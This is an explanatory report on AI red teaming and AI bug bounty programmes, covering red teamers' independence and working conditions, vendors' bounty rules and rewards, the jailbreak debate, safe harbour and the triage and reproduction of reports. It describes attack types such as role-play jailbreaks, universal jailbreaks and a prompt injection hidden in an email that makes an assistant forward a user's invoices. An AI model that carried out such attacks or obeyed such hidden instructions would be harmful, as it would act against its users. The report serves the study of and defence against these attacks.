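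Three participants in Ren and colleagues' study were engineers who also worked as red teamers. One worked on an app that lets customers try on clothes and make-up virtually, and her team went straight from finding a fault to working out where to fix it. But a university researcher in the study argued that people who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws the training suggests, and become less inventive.

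Contractors can add skills that a developer needs only briefly. In 2025 Trajectory Labs advertised a two-month contract, at $50 to $80 an hour, to test unreleased products from a leading AI company. Claru offers part-time red teaming in sessions of three or four hours and looks for people with a background in security research, journalism or law. An internal team is expensive, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) suggests that smaller AI companies may turn to specialist firms instead.

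Crowdworkers can also do red teaming. Early in developing its models, Anthropic recruited several hundred people without special training and told them to "make the AI behave badly". They also judged whether the answers were harmful. This brought in far more people than most internal teams have, but it meant that untrained workers assessed their own results.

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety work, to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies often reward such experts with prestige, free use of their models or the prospect of a job. An expert who hopes for a job may be less willing to publish an embarrassing finding.

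Microsoft launched its External Red Team Alliance in 2026. According to the company's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the alliance has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents without tying the money to particular results. Microsoft is also building a network of specialists who can join its own operations when these involve an unfamiliar language, region or technical field. The university researchers are free to choose their questions, but their work does not necessarily include independent tests of Microsoft products. The specialists may work more closely with the products, though Microsoft does not say how it will pay them or whether they may publish what they find.

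Government testers do not rely on the developer for funding, but they may need its permission to test a model. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of models posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to share all their red-team results with the government. Gillespie and colleagues note that the order has since been rescinded. Even while it was in force, seeing a company's results gave the government a weaker check than testing the model directly.

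### Who can delay a release

A red team can be outside the product group and still have no power to stop a launch. Microsoft's job notice describes the team's findings as informing business decisions, which leaves the decisions to someone else. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central pre-release process for checking that product teams have dealt with the risks. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint board that reviewed the most capable models before their first release, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*.

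The job notice also calls AI developers the red team's "customers" and asks testers to coach them. Good relations with the product teams probably help to get flaws fixed, since those teams do the repairs, but may also make it harder for testers to report a finding that would delay a customer's launch.

Companies sometimes restrict a release because of red-team findings. Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, relays a report by The Verge that Microsoft offered Grok 4 only to selected customers after its red team found serious safety problems. Earlier that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had sped up the testing and launch of DeepSeek's R1. Both models came from other companies, so neither case shows what happens when the red team objects to one of Microsoft's own flagship products.

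Ren and colleagues give a rare account of the pressure on testers. Eleven of their interviewees said that red teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said that it sometimes happened just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a missed launch date. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the defenders ought to win, to avoid trouble later.

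Another tester worked on an AI system for weather prediction. His team got into the system through a back door, paused the sensors that supplied its data and generated reports of invented disasters. The managers at first thought the fake reports might make good publicity. Later they became angry and ordered the team to stop, although the defenders could not repair the flaw.

Both of these testers worked for outside firms, which suggests that hiring contractors does not remove the pressure. A contracted firm may want the next contract as much as an employee wants a promotion. The firm could be more independent if someone other than the product's managers hired it and received its report.

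Rules can also make a test so narrow that it finds little. One interviewee helped test whether a government chatbot would repeat any terms from a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive ones. The test checked whether the chatbot met the rule, but not whether it could harm users in other ways. An engineer at an e-commerce company said their company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would concentrate on the worst.

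These accounts come from a small study of 17 interviewees, two of whom took part in pilot interviews. Five were university researchers, and some interviewees were found through the contacts of others. The study shows how managers can weaken a test without cancelling it, but not how common such pressure is in China or whether it exists at Microsoft or Google.

Secrecy makes the problem harder to detect from outside. Gillespie and colleagues warn that confidentiality agreements may prevent employees from raising concerns in public. When Sherwood News interviewed outside red teamers for OpenAI in late 2024, most thought the company was taking safety seriously. Sherwood News also noted that OpenAI had published less detail about bad behaviour in its two latest releases. The testers' good opinion is useful evidence, but readers could not check it against the full findings.

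### Working conditions

Red teamers test a model for harmful content by trying to make it produce some. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) distinguishes this from content moderation, in which people review what others have made. Red teamers adopt a persona, draw disturbing material out of the model, record how harmful it is and start again.

The most detailed figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who studied content moderators, data labellers and red teamers between June and August 2023. They surveyed 67 people, interviewed 22 and later held workshops with 14. Only nine of those surveyed did any red teaming, and four did only red teaming, so the figures for red teamers are at best a rough guide.

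Those nine spent a median of 15 hours a week with potentially harmful content, usually for about an hour and a half at a time. Most people in the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours a week. Eight of the nine encountered hate speech, and eight encountered material about self-harm. Across the sample, people who spent more hours with such content slept worse, though a survey taken at one time cannot show that the work was the cause. Average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares were rare.

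The interviews suggest that hours alone do not measure the strain of moral injury, the distress people feel when they act against their own values. One tester read white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers used language, then brought it back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful material, the worse they could feel about having done so. Some found it easier to work from a prepared list of prompts because they had not written the words themselves. Automated tools might offer similar relief, but they can also produce more material for people to review.

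Everyone in the survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. Ren and colleagues found much less support in China, where most of their interviewees' employers offered no formal psychological help. Recruitment may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues recruited through technology companies and their suppliers, and 78% of their respondents were full-time employees. Companies that neglect their workers may be less likely to pass on a survey about well-being.

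Junior staff did much of the work that Ren and colleagues describe. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another team was four part-time interns. A woman at an e-commerce company said that managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, after men complained that it affected their lives outside work. Managers considered women more likely to stay. Only two of the 17 interviewees were women, so this is evidence of what happened in one team, not of a general pattern.

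Contract work can make these problems harder to deal with. *When Testing AI Tests Us* reports that many red teamers are not full-time employees of the companies whose models they test, and so may lack benefits that cover mental healthcare. Gillespie and colleagues add that labour protections become harder to enforce when companies outsource work to suppliers in several countries. In a survey of 160 data workers and 15 interviews, the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity also found complicated chains of contractors within the United States. Their study covers data work in general, and none of these studies includes a comparable survey of contracted red teamers alone.

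## What AI bug bounty programmes accept and what they pay

A company's published bounty rules show what it regards as a flaw and how much it thinks a report is worth. Most bounty rules for AI products date from 2023 or later.

### The first AI bounties

In December 2018 the travel site Tripadvisor told researchers that its AI product was outside the scope of its bounty, the earliest reference to AI that Piao and colleagues found in a vendor's reporting policy. The study lists Asana, which makes project-management software, as the first to accept prompt injection, in 2020, but gives the month as March in one place and June in another. Either date would be surprisingly early, since prompt injection became a common topic only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Only three vendors changed their AI rules in 2021 and 2022.

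OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023 with a maximum reward of $20,000. Fortune (2023) reported that most early payments were between $200 and $300, although one researcher had already earned $6,500. OpenAI asked for reports of flaws in its software and in the channels it uses to share data with other companies, but excluded problems with the safety of its models' answers.

Microsoft's first AI bounty, for the chatbot in its Bing search engine, offered $2,000 to $15,000, according to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*. Researchers could earn a reward by making the chatbot reveal confidential information, or by getting round the limits on its behaviour and session length.

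Google (2023) published its own criteria that October, presenting them as part of its work on the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made at the White House in July. The criteria drew on the attacks that Google's AI red team had described earlier in the year. They covered largely the same attacks, from prompt attacks to model theft, but added conditions to each.

Under Google's criteria, a prompt injection qualified if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or assets. Someone who extracted a product's hidden instructions could earn a reward only if those instructions contained sensitive information. Extracted training data had to be sensitive and non-public. An input that made a model misclassify qualified if the model was acting as a security control, such as a filter for malicious files, and an attacker could trigger the error reliably. For model theft,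 the researcher had to extract the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model.

Nearly all these conditions require a victim, or a loss to Google itself. For that reason, Google would not pay for jailbreaks or false answers in the researcher's own session, or for harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible. It also sent copyright complaints to a separate channel.

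### A survey of 264 vendors

Google's rules are unusually detailed. To find out what other companies do, Piao and colleagues used product lists from Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories that include model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. After merging duplicates, they had 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, a criterion that would exclude a shop that only installs a chatbot on its website.

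The researchers looked for each company's reporting policy in the standard files where websites list security contacts, on bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and through web searches. They found a reporting channel at 168 companies and sorted the contents of each policy under 15 headings, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. They then examined more closely the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws, and found 422 relevant passages. Two researchers independently coded a random sample of 100 passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and one of them coded the rest. The team also used archived pages to track changes in the rules up to August 2025.

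Forty per cent of the vendors offered bounties. Another 16% had a vulnerability disclosure programme without payment, and 21 vendors, or 8%, offered only a contact address or similar channel. The researchers found no public reporting channel for the remaining 36%. Some of these vendors may have had one that was hard to find, but a person trying to report a flaw would probably have missed it too.

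Among data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel, compared with 8% of model providers. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find these platforms harder to reach and attack than a public chatbot.

Only 18% of vendors mentioned AI risks in their policies. The share was again higher among model providers (48%) than among other vendors (17%). A researcher who finds a flaw in a product built on another company's model is therefore more likely to find relevant rules in the model provider's policy than in the product vendor's.

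The study sorts the vendors into three profiles: proactive, silent and restrictive. The 46 proactive vendors fall into three smaller groups, shown separately here.

| Profile | Vendors | Approach to AI flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive: active supporters | 9 | Encourage reports and explain what qualifies | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic |
| Proactive: integrationists | 29 | Add AI products or flaws to their existing rules, with little explanation | Amazon, Apple, Nvidia |
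| Proactive: back channel | 8 | Offer no reward, but provide another place to report | OpenAI, GitHub, Cohere |
| Silent | 115 | Have a reporting channel, but do not mention AI flaws in their own rules | Cursor, Samsung, Zoom |
| Restrictive | 103 | Have no channel (96) or refuse AI reports (7) | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

The study counts 48 vendors that mention AI flaws, but the proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports already add up to 53. The profiles also describe vendors as of 2025. OpenAI no longer belongs in the back-channel group because it opened its public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026.

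A vendor may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection flaw that allowed code to run, though its policy never mentioned AI. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added AI flaws to the categories on their reporting forms, so researchers can report them to such vendors, but they have to do the work before learning whether it qualifies.

### Which flaws vendors accept

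Piao and colleagues found 140 statements from vendors that addressed AI, each accepting or excluding a particular kind of flaw. The paper's percentages for a few of these are inconsistent, so the counts are safer to rely on.

| Group in the study | Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Data access | 9 | 0 |
| | Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| | Authentication | 2 | 0 |
| | System integrity | 5 | 1 |
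| | Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| | Resource consumption | 1 | 1 |
| AI models | Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| | Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| | Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| | Inference attacks, which reveal facts about the training data | 4 | 1 |
| | Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| | Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| | Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| AI features | Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| | Policy violations | 4 | 1 |
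| | Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| | Hallucination | 1 | 6 |
| | Others | 3 | 4 |

Vendors accepted 29 of the 32 flaws in the first group, which they defined by the damage done. They accepted model extraction flaws nearly as often, probably because extraction threatens the vendor's own property.

Vendors accepted prompt injection in 10 of 14 mentions, but jailbreaking in only 3 of 11. This is probably because prompt injection can make a product act against its user, whereas the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually its user.

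These counts are small. The sample of 264 vendors contained 14 mentions of prompt injection, so most companies had stated no position on it. The counts also do not show how companies treat the reports they receive. A vendor that lists prompt injection as eligible may still reject most examples as harmless.

Eight vendors said they excluded AI flaws because the flaws lacked demonstrable impact. Seven said the behaviour was expected, including Skyscanner, a travel search company, which described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five said reports were hard to reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem directly.

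This leaves a gap between what bounties cover and what the public hears about. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, which favours visible failures over quiet data theft. The researchers recommend that vendors at least monitor offensive and false answers and share enough data for outsiders to study them, but they do not conclude that bounties should cover them.

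Most vendors that pay for AI flaws pay the same rates for them as for conventional flaws. The researchers found 33 bounties that covered AI flaws and had public reward information, and 20 of them did this. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, often because the vendor classed its AI products as core assets, and four paid less. No vendor offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional ones.

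### Rules and rewards at five developers

Several large developers have since revised their rewards. The table uses the most recent figures for Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and relies on the 2025 survey for Anthropic and Meta.

| Programme | What it accepts | Limits and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model | Excludes jailbreaks and other content problems. Pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
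| OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw and $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways round its account controls | Excludes jailbreaks. Pays up to $7,500 |
| Microsoft's Copilot bounty | 14 types of flaw, conventional and AI-specific | Pays $250 to $30,000, depending on the type, severity and quality of the report |
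| Anthropic | Reports of safety problems in Claude, including attacks on its safeguards | Defines jailbreaking as getting round the model's built-in security measures and ethical guidelines |
| Meta | AI flaws, with particular attention to model theft and adversarial examples | Excludes behaviour that nobody can reproduce consistently, and deducts from the reward for factors such as limited internal access |

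Google opened its dedicated AI programme in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, a flaw counts as AI-related if interaction with a language model or other generative system is integral to it. An exposed database of conversations would not qualify and would fall under Google's ordinary bounty programme.

Google appears to pay for prompt injections only when they cause harm that its programme covers. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the exclusions, alongside jailbreaks and alignment issues. But Google accepts attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and prompt injection is an obvious way to do both. On this reading, a researcher who only makes Gemini, Google's assistant, follow a hidden instruction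 to change its writing style would earn nothing.

Google also varies its rewards by product. An attack that changes a victim's account or data can earn $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app, but $15,000 in a standard product such as AI Studio, a tool for developers. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either kind of product and up to $10,000 in less central ones.

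Reports of model theft earn much less, at most $5,000 according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, though the weights of a leading model are among the most valuable things a developer owns. A researcher who reached the weights through a conventional break-in might earn more, because a single panel now considers Google's security and abuse reward tables together and pays the higher amount.

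#### OpenAI's two price lists

OpenAI runs separate bug bounty programmes for security and safety. The safety programme accepts problems that could cause real harm but do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability, such as an agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's website on a large scale. Staff from both programmes sort the reports and can move a report from one programme to the other, which may affect the reward. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the safety programme's maximum reward as $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear recommendations for reducing it.

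The security programme pays far more, especially since OpenAI raised its rewards on 2 November 2026. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Before the increase, researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* described that sum as low compared with what OpenAI's competitors pay.

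The headline figure of $172,000 depends on several bonuses. An exceptional flaw can earn a base reward of $100,000, which was already the maximum. OpenAI multiplies this by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recently launched feature and by 1.15 if the report is high quality, which together give $149,500. Researchers in the highest of five loyalty tiers receive a further bonus, which must also be a multiplier of 1.15 because OpenAI's worked example comes to $171,925.

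Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports another of OpenAI's examples, in which the reward for taking over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure is the new $30,000 base for a critical flaw with all three bonuses added. An equally good report about an older feature would earn $34,500 before any loyalty bonus. OpenAI gave both of its figures as illustrations, not records of payments.

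#### Microsoft and the quality of reports

Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* reports that Microsoft's Copilot programme first covered three kinds of AI-specific flaw and later expanded to 14 types. The original three were inference manipulation, which changes a model's answers without altering the model; model manipulation, which alters the model; and inferential information disclosure, which extracts information about the model or its training data. The additions include conventional flaws such as unsafe handling of untrusted data.

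Microsoft seems to have lowered its rewards for some AI-specific flaws when it widened the programme's scope. One version of its reward table, presumably the older one, lists only the original three types of flaw, with rewards of up to $30,000 for each. Another version covers more types and lists a maximum of $8,000 for a critical case of inference manipulation, while the highest rewards are for flaws such as code injection and model manipulation.

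Payments in that second table also depend on the quality of the report. The same critical flaw would earn $8,000 with a high-quality report, $5,000 with a medium one and $2,000 with a poor one. In October 2026 Microsoft (2026) began rating reports across its bounties simply as "Complete" or "Not Complete".

Other companies have started to pay more selectively, partly because AI tools have made reports easier to produce. GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting subsidiary, cut its public rewards by at least half in July 2026. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), a critical flaw now earns a fixed $10,000 in the public programme, compared with $20,000 to $30,000 or more before. Researchers in an invitation-only tier can still earn at least $30,000. A researcher can become eligible for that tier with one critical, two high-severity,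 four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings.

Google temporarily stopped accepting reports about flaws in its open-source products after a rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). The pause did not apply to Google's AI programme.

Higher rewards for trusted researchers make sense for a company that has to check every report, but a newcomer who understands language models and has no record in conventional security starts on the lower rate. Google plans to make learning easier by publishing successful reports. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will normally publish any report submitted to its main programme from 1 December 2026 that earns $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Researchers can remain anonymous and suggest edits before publication.

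### The argument over jailbreaks

After the first year of its AI bounty, Google gave three reasons for refusing to pay for jailbreaks. Each has some merit, but none is conclusive on its own.

A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on other people hard to assess. This is a good reason to reject a report that a chatbot wrote something rude, but a weaker one when the model reveals dangerous knowledge. If a jailbroken model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims will be people who never used the product. Google accepts that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects", so it mainly objects that they are hard to price.

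Google also has trouble identifying duplicates. Its bounty rewards the first person to report a flaw, so staff must decide whether two reports describe the same one. Suppose one researcher gets a forbidden answer by asking a model to play a chemistry teacher, and another gets it by asking the model to play a retired soldier. If Google treats these as separate flaws, it could keep paying for variations on one trick. If it treats all role-play as a single flaw, the second researcher gets nothing, even if the soldier version needs a different fix.

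Finally, the lack of a complete fix cannot explain why bounties treat jailbreaks and prompt injection so differently, because both may lack one. The number of possible jailbreaks for a model may be infinite, and Google doubts that anyone can prevent them all. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix either, yet most vendors that mention it accept reports of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that companies can usually stop a jailbreak once they know of it, which suggests that individual jailbreak reports have some value.

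Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature. Google may not want to remove the feature, but it can make large-scale misuse harder. Google pays for reports of abuse risks in its other services, so this distinction alone does not rule out a bounty for jailbreaks.

Academics and bounty hunters have repeatedly asked Google to broaden the scope of its bounty programme. Many were already looking for jailbreaks without expecting a reward. A developer that doesn't pay for these findings may still receive them, but researchers have less reason to write a careful report or to wait for a fix before publishing. Google usually pays bounties only to researchers who give it time to fix the flaw, but this condition gives them no reason to wait if their findings don't qualify for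 payment.

OpenAI's public bug bounty programme for safety issues excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

In 2026, OpenAI raised the top reward in its private campaign on biological risks from $25,000 to $50,000, more than six times the maximum in its public safety programme. Researchers must apply to join the campaign. The top reward is for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden questions. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

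This kind of campaign avoids much of the difficulty Google describes. The company chooses a harm it already considers serious, so its staff don't have to judge the impact of every strange answer. It also requires a universal method, which excludes most small variations in wording. The company can limit access to vetted participants, which matters when a successful report might contain dangerous biological information.

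The drawback is that the company decides which harms deserve a campaign. Someone who discovers that a chatbot reliably encourages self-harm may find no suitable campaign open, and would then need the public programme to make an exception. Anthropic reduces this risk by inviting a broader range of reports about safety problems in Claude, but it then has more borderline cases to judge.

### Safe harbour

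Researchers who probe a computer system without permission can break anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even if they intend to report what they find, and the company might take action against them. A safe harbour clause reduces this risk for those who follow the company's rules.

AI researchers also risk losing their accounts, which they usually need to test a model. An automated monitor may be unable to distinguish a researcher's attempt to obtain instructions for a weapon from a criminal's. The company could then suspend the researcher's account without going to court, and the research would stop. A promise not to sue is therefore of limited use to researchers unless it also protects their accounts.

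In a 2024 position paper, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a safe harbour specifically for AI evaluation and red teaming, under which developers would protect good-faith safety research from account suspension as well as legal action. Piao and colleagues cite this paper and a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and others among several criticisms of AI vendors' security practices. The 2025 paper calls for standard reporting and legal protection for outside researchers.

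Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. Companies with more thorough policies are more likely to both mention AI and include a safe harbour clause, so this does not mean that adding AI to a policy leads a company to protect researchers.

The percentages also leave out vendors with no policy. Applying them to the 48 policies that mention AI and the 120 that don't gives about 54 vendors with a safe harbour clause, or roughly one in five of the 264. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers identified these clauses by their headings and could have missed a promise elsewhere in the text.

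Many policies are vague about what researchers must do to stay within the rules. Only 36% of the policies that did not mention AI set out any legal requirements, and three-quarters of those told researchers to obey all applicable laws without naming a particular one. Some AI policies prohibit any action that could harm the vendor's language models, which is hard to interpret when a test is meant to make a model misbehave.

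A researcher's legal protection may also depend on the programme's scope. If a safe harbour covers only research that the programme allows, a person who tests for jailbreaks at a company that excludes them would get no reward and may have no legal protection, however responsibly they behave.

Google leaves some room for such work in its general terms of use, where the policy on prohibited uses of generative AI makes an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Google has told researchers that this allows academics, journalists and security specialists to report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons in its products, although it prefers detailed reports to go to the bounty programme first. The exception is weaker than an explicit promise not to suspend an account, because Google still decides whether a particular test was scientific.

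No company can give permission on behalf of another. OpenAI's safety programme, for example, covers risks from the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data, but it requires researchers to obey the terms of any third party whose service they test. A researcher testing whether an instruction hidden in an email can make OpenAI's agent access a calendar run by another company may therefore need permission from both companies, and perhaps from the email provider.

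## How a report is reproduced, sorted and passed on

A researcher who has permission from every company involved in a test still has to convince triage staff that the flaw is real. Triage means checking, reproducing, ranking and routing incoming reports. Some companies do this themselves, and others leave much of it to a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. AI-specific flaws are harder to triage because the same steps may work for the researcher and later fail for the company.

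### From submission to disclosure

When someone reports that an email can make an assistant forward its user's invoices, staff first check whether the report contains enough information to act on. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 specialists from 32 organisations while designing FLARE-AI, and found that developers need the model's name and version, the researcher's location (because laws differ) and how the researcher accessed the model, such as through a website or another company's app. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name, or a free-text box for everything else.

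*The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, Pan's guide for companies setting up such programmes, recommends that researchers also list the tools the agent could use, say how many of their attempts succeeded, and include a transcript of at least one success.

Someone then tries to reproduce the attack, typically by sending the same email to a test account and asking the assistant for a summary. If the invoices go out, staff check for duplicate reports. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts could flood a reporting system, and suggested that software should compare reports by meaning instead of looking for identical text. Staff still have to decide how similar two reports must be to count as duplicates. One practical test is whether a single fix would stop both attacks.

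The severity of a report depends on what the attack achieved. Pan warns mainly against putting every AI finding into one category, because a rude answer would then have the same priority as a leak of another customer's records. Many companies rate conventional flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score out of ten. Pan points out that its designers had code in mind, not the behaviour of agents, and recommends that programmes write their own AI examples for each level of severity. A leak of private invoices through an ordinary request for a summary would rank near the top of the scale.

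Routing sends the report to a team that can act on it. At OpenAI, a report about the invoice email would start in the safety programme. If the researcher had found a way to open other people's mailboxes without permission, the report would belong in the security programme.

The product team then repairs the flaw, perhaps by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. Pan suggests a deadline for reducing the danger, since retraining a model can take much longer than adding a filter or removing a tool. Pan thinks the worst outcome for a programme is an AI team that closes reports as "expected probabilistic behavior", because researchers will soon stop sending them.

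After a retest, the company settles the reward and the researcher can publish. Google asks for reasonable notice before publication but does not try to control what researchers disclose. It describes this policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Its staff regularly comment on researchers' drafts. To disclose an AI flaw honestly, a researcher may have to say that the attack now works less often and could return in a later version of the model.

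### Why a real flaw may not appear

After its first year of paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products, Google said that its staff sometimes could not reproduce a result even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording.

Reports can be hard to reproduce partly because the researcher and the checker may not be testing the same model under the same conditions. Closely related models can respond differently to the same request, and a single model can respond differently if its standing instructions or the conversation before the attack change. Developers also keep adjusting their models, so a flaw can disappear and later come back. Google said it would look for ways to collect the technical details needed to recreate a session without invading users' privacy.

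Chance also makes a report hard to reproduce, because a model usually selects each token partly at random. Google's staff said that after a failed attempt they cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears "about once every hundred times" and they need to keep trying.

Simple probability shows how long they might have to try. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and one attempt does not affect the next. The probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one success is:

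1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Google's flaw appears once in a hundred attempts (*p* = 0.01), so a checker who makes ten attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing it and needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance. An attacker doesn't need that much certainty, and 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate of the attack | Chance of seeing it in 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts |
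|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 89% | 14 | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 59 | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 299 | 63% |

The formula assumes a constant success rate, which Google's account gives good reason to doubt. If the developer has changed the model since the researcher tested it, the rate may have dropped to zero, and 299 failures would not be evidence that the original report was false. The version and settings in the report therefore matter as much as the number of attempts.

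If an attack fails ten times in a row when retested after a repair, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because an attack with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. A hundred straight failures lower this upper limit to about 3%, and 299 lower it to 1%. These retests cover only the wording in the report, so a careful tester would also try variations.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

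Because an attack can succeed by chance, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires attacks that hijack a user's agent to work at least half the time. The announcement gives no percentage for the programme's other categories, such as agents that take other harmful actions.

The rule saves a lot of work. If an attack really succeeds half the time, a checker who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. The rule also gives researchers a clear target, and a reliable attack helps engineers tell whether a repair has worked.

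But one success doesn't show that the rate is above 50%, and OpenAI does not say how many attempts its staff make. To see how much this matters, imagine a simple procedure, which is an illustration and not OpenAI's own method. A checker makes ten attempts and accepts the report if at least five succeed. The probability of exactly *k* successes is:

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*)

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten attempts succeed. By this formula, a flaw with a true success rate of 60%, which meets OpenAI's standard, would produce four or fewer successes about 17% of the time, and the checker would then wrongly reject it. A flaw with a true rate of 40% would produce five or more successes about 37% of the time, and the checker would then wrongly accept it.

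More attempts would reduce both error rates. If the checker made 100 attempts and required 50 successes, the rates would fall to about 2% and 3%. But an agent may need several minutes to read a mailbox and carry out a task, so 100 attempts could take most of a working day unless the company automates them.

A checker who relies on the researcher's own count can also overestimate how often an attack works. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time, a researcher could run three batches of ten attempts and submit only the best one, which would have five or more successes about 75% of the time. Programmes can guard against this by asking researchers to report every attempt or by running their own tests.

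A more serious objection is that the rule measures an attack's reliability but ignores how much damage it does. Pan calculates that a hidden instruction with an 8% success rate could cause 80,000 unauthorised money transfers a day through an agent that makes a million tool calls a day. This assumes that every call involves an attack, which is implausible.

A low success rate may also just mean that nobody has worked on the attack for long. Nasr and colleagues' automated search, for example, usually defeated defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. Because of OpenAI's rule, a researcher whose attack works 10% of the time could decide to improve the attack before submitting it, but users would be better off if OpenAI learned about it earlier.

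Pan's alternative is to ask for a success rate over at least 20 attempts and pay more for attacks that work more often. An attack that works 8% of the time has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, though 20 are too few to measure its rate precisely. A programme could combine the two approaches by setting a 50% minimum success rate for minor harms and a much lower minimum for attacks that move money or leak private data. That would take more staff time per report, and many programmes have had less staff time to spare since early 2026.

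### More reports in 2026

Researchers now use AI to find flaws and write reports. Most of the figures below cover ordinary software as well as AI products, so they measure growth in reports written with AI, not in reports about flaws in AI. Both kinds of report add work for the same kinds of triage teams.

HackerOne, one of the largest bounty platforms, received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 22% more than in the second quarter. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the change to February, when more capable models became available. Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage, says the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving, but does not publish the share of reports that are valid.

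HackerOne's triage seems to have roughly kept pace with the growth in reports. In October, it moved about 2.4 times as many reports towards a decision as a year earlier, and it checked 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. These figures come from HackerOne itself, which sells triage.

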